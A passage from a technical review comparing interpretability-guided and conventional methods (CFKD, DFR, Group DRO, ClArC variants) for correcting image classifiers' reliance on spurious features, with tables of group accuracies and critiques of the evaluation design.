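| Mean of all nine | 64.7; 22.3 | 68.8; 35.8 | 71.3; 48.4 | 75.2; 47.9 | 78.9; 60.5 | 84.1; 63.4 |
| Mean of Squares and watermark | 57.5; 5.5 | 60.4; 22.6 | 64.7; 39.2 | 73.8; 35.6 | 80.3; 58.2 | 88.1; 75.5 |
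| Mean of the other five | 70.4; 35.6 | 75.5; 46.4 | 76.6; 55.7 | 76.3; 57.8 | 77.9; 62.4 | 80.9; 53.8 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points. DFR had the best average there, with P-ClArC and Group DRO less than a point behind.

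Delzer and Bender conclude that repairs based on interpretability generally do better than the other two. Most of the lead comes from settings where they planted a simple feature, either the background brightness in Squares or a watermark. In those settings, CFKD's mean average group accuracy is 23 points above Group DRO's. In the other five, the lead is 4 points, and P-ClArC is no better than Group DRO.

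CFKD's mean worst-group accuracy in those five settings is slightly below Group DRO's. Without asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD would lead by 58.2% to 50.8%. RR-ClArC has the best mean with or without that setting.

Small differences in the table mean little. The smallest test group for blond hair has 165 images, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of about 4 points. CFKD and RR-ClArC differ by 3.7 points in the symmetric version, which amounts to six images. The follicle test set has only about 150 images in total, which is probably why four repairs have exactly the same worst-group accuracy.

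### The judge had seen balanced data

Delzer and Bender used a network trained on a version of the data with equally sized groups as CFKD's teacher. The teacher helped CFKD by labelling the new images and by determining when to stop training, because CFKD keeps the model version whose counterfactuals the teacher most often accepts. The other methods had to choose a model version using the validation images, which included two per minority group.

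Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could replace the judge network and accurately classify images from the rare groups. That is reasonable for smiles and hair colour. But a developer without such an expert would need balanced data to train the judge, and the lack of balanced data is the original problem. A fairer comparison would also let DFR retrain its last layer on the judge's training images. Delzer and Bender do not list the judge among their limitations.

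### DFR and Group DRO started from a network that had memorised its data

In the eight small settings, DFR retrained the last layer on 32 images, eight from each group. The network had already been trained on these images and in most cases classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the weights. Delzer and Bender concede that this probably made DFR less effective. They did not want to hold images back for DFR, because all the repairs would then have started from a network trained on even less data.

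They also fine-tuned the existing last layer, without the weight penalty and the averaging over subsets in Kirichenko and colleagues' original version of DFR.

The follicle results suggest how much this matters. DFR had 372 images there, of which the network had classified only 81.6% correctly before the repair. DFR raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points, to within 1.2 points of CFKD's, and had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods.

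Group DRO had a similar problem. It normally trains a network from the start, but here it began with a network that had usually already memorised the minority images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that the low initial loss probably limited its effect.

Memorisation can't explain every weak result, however. In the symmetric watermark setting, the uncorrected network classified only 12.5% of its worst training group correctly, so there was plenty of loss left to reduce. Yet DFR and Group DRO raised average group accuracy by only 6.2 and 5.0 points. Eight images may be too few to represent a group of faces, as the researchers also suggest. CFKD avoids this limit by making more images.

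### Two validation images are too few to choose a model

With two validation images in a minority group, a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so a long search will often find a version that does well by luck. The search for P-ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes and two kinds of concept activation vector (CAV), which already makes 52 combinations. Suppose each version gets a new minority image right 30% of the time, and the versions make independent mistakes. In an asymmetric setting, each version then has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.91^{52}$, or 99%. Real versions resemble one another, so the true chance is lower, but a perfect validation score is still weak evidence of a good repair.

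In Delzer and Bender's experiments on asymmetric blond hair, P-ClArC's validation score was highest with the projection after layer 1, but its test accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 6. Even on follicles, which has more validation images, their search chose a version with an average group accuracy of 76.6%, while the same version with a pattern CAV would have reached 81.1%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than CFKD's lead over DFR or RR-ClArC on that dataset.

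The unreliable choice of settings probably hurt P-ClArC and RR-ClArC more than DFR and Group DRO, which have fewer to search. So it doesn't explain why the two ClArC methods did better on average.

### The study is not independent of CFKD's developers

Bender helped develop CFKD, and Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper that tested it on these datasets. The two papers share five settings: the four symmetric ones and follicles. In these settings, the average group accuracies for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical in both papers, so the later study does not confirm them with new measurements.

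DFR's average group accuracy differed by about nine points between the two studies on both datasets. On symmetric Camelyon17, it was 71.9% in the experiments by Bender and colleagues and 63.2% in the later study. On follicles, it was 73.3% in the first study and 82.7% in the second. These differences are a reason for caution about DFR's place in the ranking.

The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric settings. CFKD had the best average group accuracy in two of them, and RR-ClArC and DFR were each best in one. CFKD still had the highest mean over the four, at 85.2% compared with 81.7% for RR-ClArC.

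Delzer and Bender also concede that they tested one architecture, two-class tasks and one spurious feature at a time. They say their results indicate practical trends, not an absolute ranking.

### When SpRAy supplies the group labels

Four of the five repairs need labels for the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by their heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine settings. The table gives average group accuracy in percent, first with true labels and then with SpRAy's labels.

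| Setting (2026) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
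| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |
| Mean | 63.7 | 69.6 → 65.7 | 71.0 → 70.2 | 77.6 → 74.3 | 79.1 → 75.8 |

Where SpRAy produced usable labels, they preserved most of the gain from every method except DFR. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but in the symmetric watermark setting, only 20% of the 30 images SpRAy put in one of the minority groups belonged there. SpRAy gave no usable labels for gender in either version of the blond-hair dataset.

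The bad labels also affected the choice of model. In the symmetric watermark setting, one of the 20 RR-ClArC versions with the best validation scores did nearly as well on the test set as the best version trained with true labels. The researchers did not choose it because mislabelled validation images gave another version a higher score.

SpRAy also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They had to try many layers and settings, and heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily cluster well. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have obtained the same labels.

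In some of the failures, SpRAy found correlations that nobody had planted. On Camelyon17, it grouped slides by whether a black bar covered part of the image, and by chance the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. On the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they could not measure how much the networks relied on them. SpRAy may therefore be more useful for finding a suspicious feature than for labelling a known one.

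SpRAy seems to work better on distinct objects. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that it isolated a cluster of images with pacemakers. In Delzer and Bender's test, by contrast, every photograph had the watermark, and only its opacity varied.

### Larger minority groups and pretrained networks

When Bender and colleagues increased the number of images in Squares and the watermarked faces, DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD, although CFKD stayed ahead. With UNI, the pretrained pathology network, CFKD's lead over DFR was much smaller, and so was the benefit of repair itself. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised UNI's average group accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points, compared with 23.4 points for the network trained from scratch.

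Waterbirds and CelebA allow a broader comparison. Their smallest groups have 56 and 1,387 training images, and researchers usually start from a pretrained network. The table compares three repairs guided by interpretability with whichever of DFR or Group DRO did better in the same set of results. Medina and colleagues' comparison includes only Group DRO. The figures for ExMap, which infers groups from heatmaps, come from Garg and colleagues' comparison.

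| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, guided | Waterbirds, DFR or Group DRO | CelebA, guided | CelebA, DFR or Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-weight edit, Hakemi and colleagues | 93.2% | 92.9% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| eX2L with MAE, Medina and colleagues | 87.5% | 86.0% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 92.1% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

The guided repairs lead by a negligible 0.3 to 1.5 points on Waterbirds and trail by 1.5 to 4.9 points on CelebA, so the ranking from the small datasets doesn't hold here. None of these comparisons includes CFKD or RR-ClArC, so they don't show how those two would do with larger groups. On MetaShift, Hakemi and colleagues' edit beat DFR by 5.5 points, so guided repairs can still do better on some datasets.

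Other researchers have also had good results with DFR. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that DFR was consistently competitive with Group DRO, with reweighting images, and with discarding images to balance the groups, and that it sometimes beat them. The paper's own method, DAR, did better than DFR. DFR works on features already averaged over the whole picture, which mixes the bird with its background. DAR replaces that average with a learned weighting of locations, so it can give the bird more weight before the two are mixed.

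The two kinds of repair can also be combined. Yeo and colleagues' edits to CLIP's attention heads improved a classifier that had already been trained with extra weight on minority images. Delzer and Bender also suggest using Group DRO for the fine-tuning stage of P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which already require the same labels as Group DRO.

### How much human input each method needs

The comparison depends on human work as well as accuracy, because the methods need different kinds of work. The table gives the amounts for one of the 1,000-image settings, assuming people supply all the labels and judgments.

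| Method | What people supply | Approximate amount | Must they know the spurious feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | group labels for a balanced set and for validation | 32 training and 200 validation images | yes |
| Group DRO | group labels for all images | 1,000 images | yes |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | labels for the spurious feature in at least one class, and group labels for validation | 400 training and 200 validation images | yes |
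| SpRAy, to replace those labels | outlines of clusters and a judgment of what each one means | many plots per dataset | in practice, yes |
| CFKD | a judgment of whether each counterfactual has changed class | 4,000 images | no |

DFR's figure is lower than the real effort because someone has to check nearly all the training images of a class to find the eight in a rare group. CFKD's figure is high because the researchers generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image.

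The judgments also differ in difficulty. Almost anyone can label a slide as pink or purple, but deciding whether a generated slide shows a tumour takes a pathologist, and even then there is no correct answer to check against. When CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender could not tell what was wrong with its counterfactuals by looking at them. But a pathologist can do CFKD's task without knowing anything about machine learning or suspecting that the stain is a problem.

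A newer version of CFKD aims to reduce this work by having a person judge directions in the representation instead of single images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes DiDAE, which moves an image's representation along one direction from a dictionary and turns the result back into a picture. A person looks at a cluster of these pictures and decides once whether the direction is spurious. With 20 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction, judging every image would take 10,000 decisions, while judging directions takes 20.

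DiDAE is also much faster than the method CFKD normally uses. On Squares, it made about 64 counterfactuals per second, while the other method made about 0.02, so 4,000 would take about a minute instead of 56 hours. Using DiDAE, the repair closed 82.6% of the gap to perfect average group accuracy with a labelled dictionary and 75.7% with an unlabelled one, compared with 88.8% for the slower method. However, Bender and Morik had trained the encoder to output the true brightness of the square and the background, so this experiment does not test whether DiDAE can separate an unknown feature.

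Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic example in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They examined a linear classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars using the representation of DINOv3, a large pretrained network. They took a dictionary of 6,144 features from a public sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by how often changing one of them in a picture changed the classifier's answer.

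The two high-ranking spurious features were graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported for freight cars, and a view straight down a receding railway track, which earlier work had not reported. One round of CFKD repaired the track shortcut with one human decision and raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, though the classifier had little room to improve.
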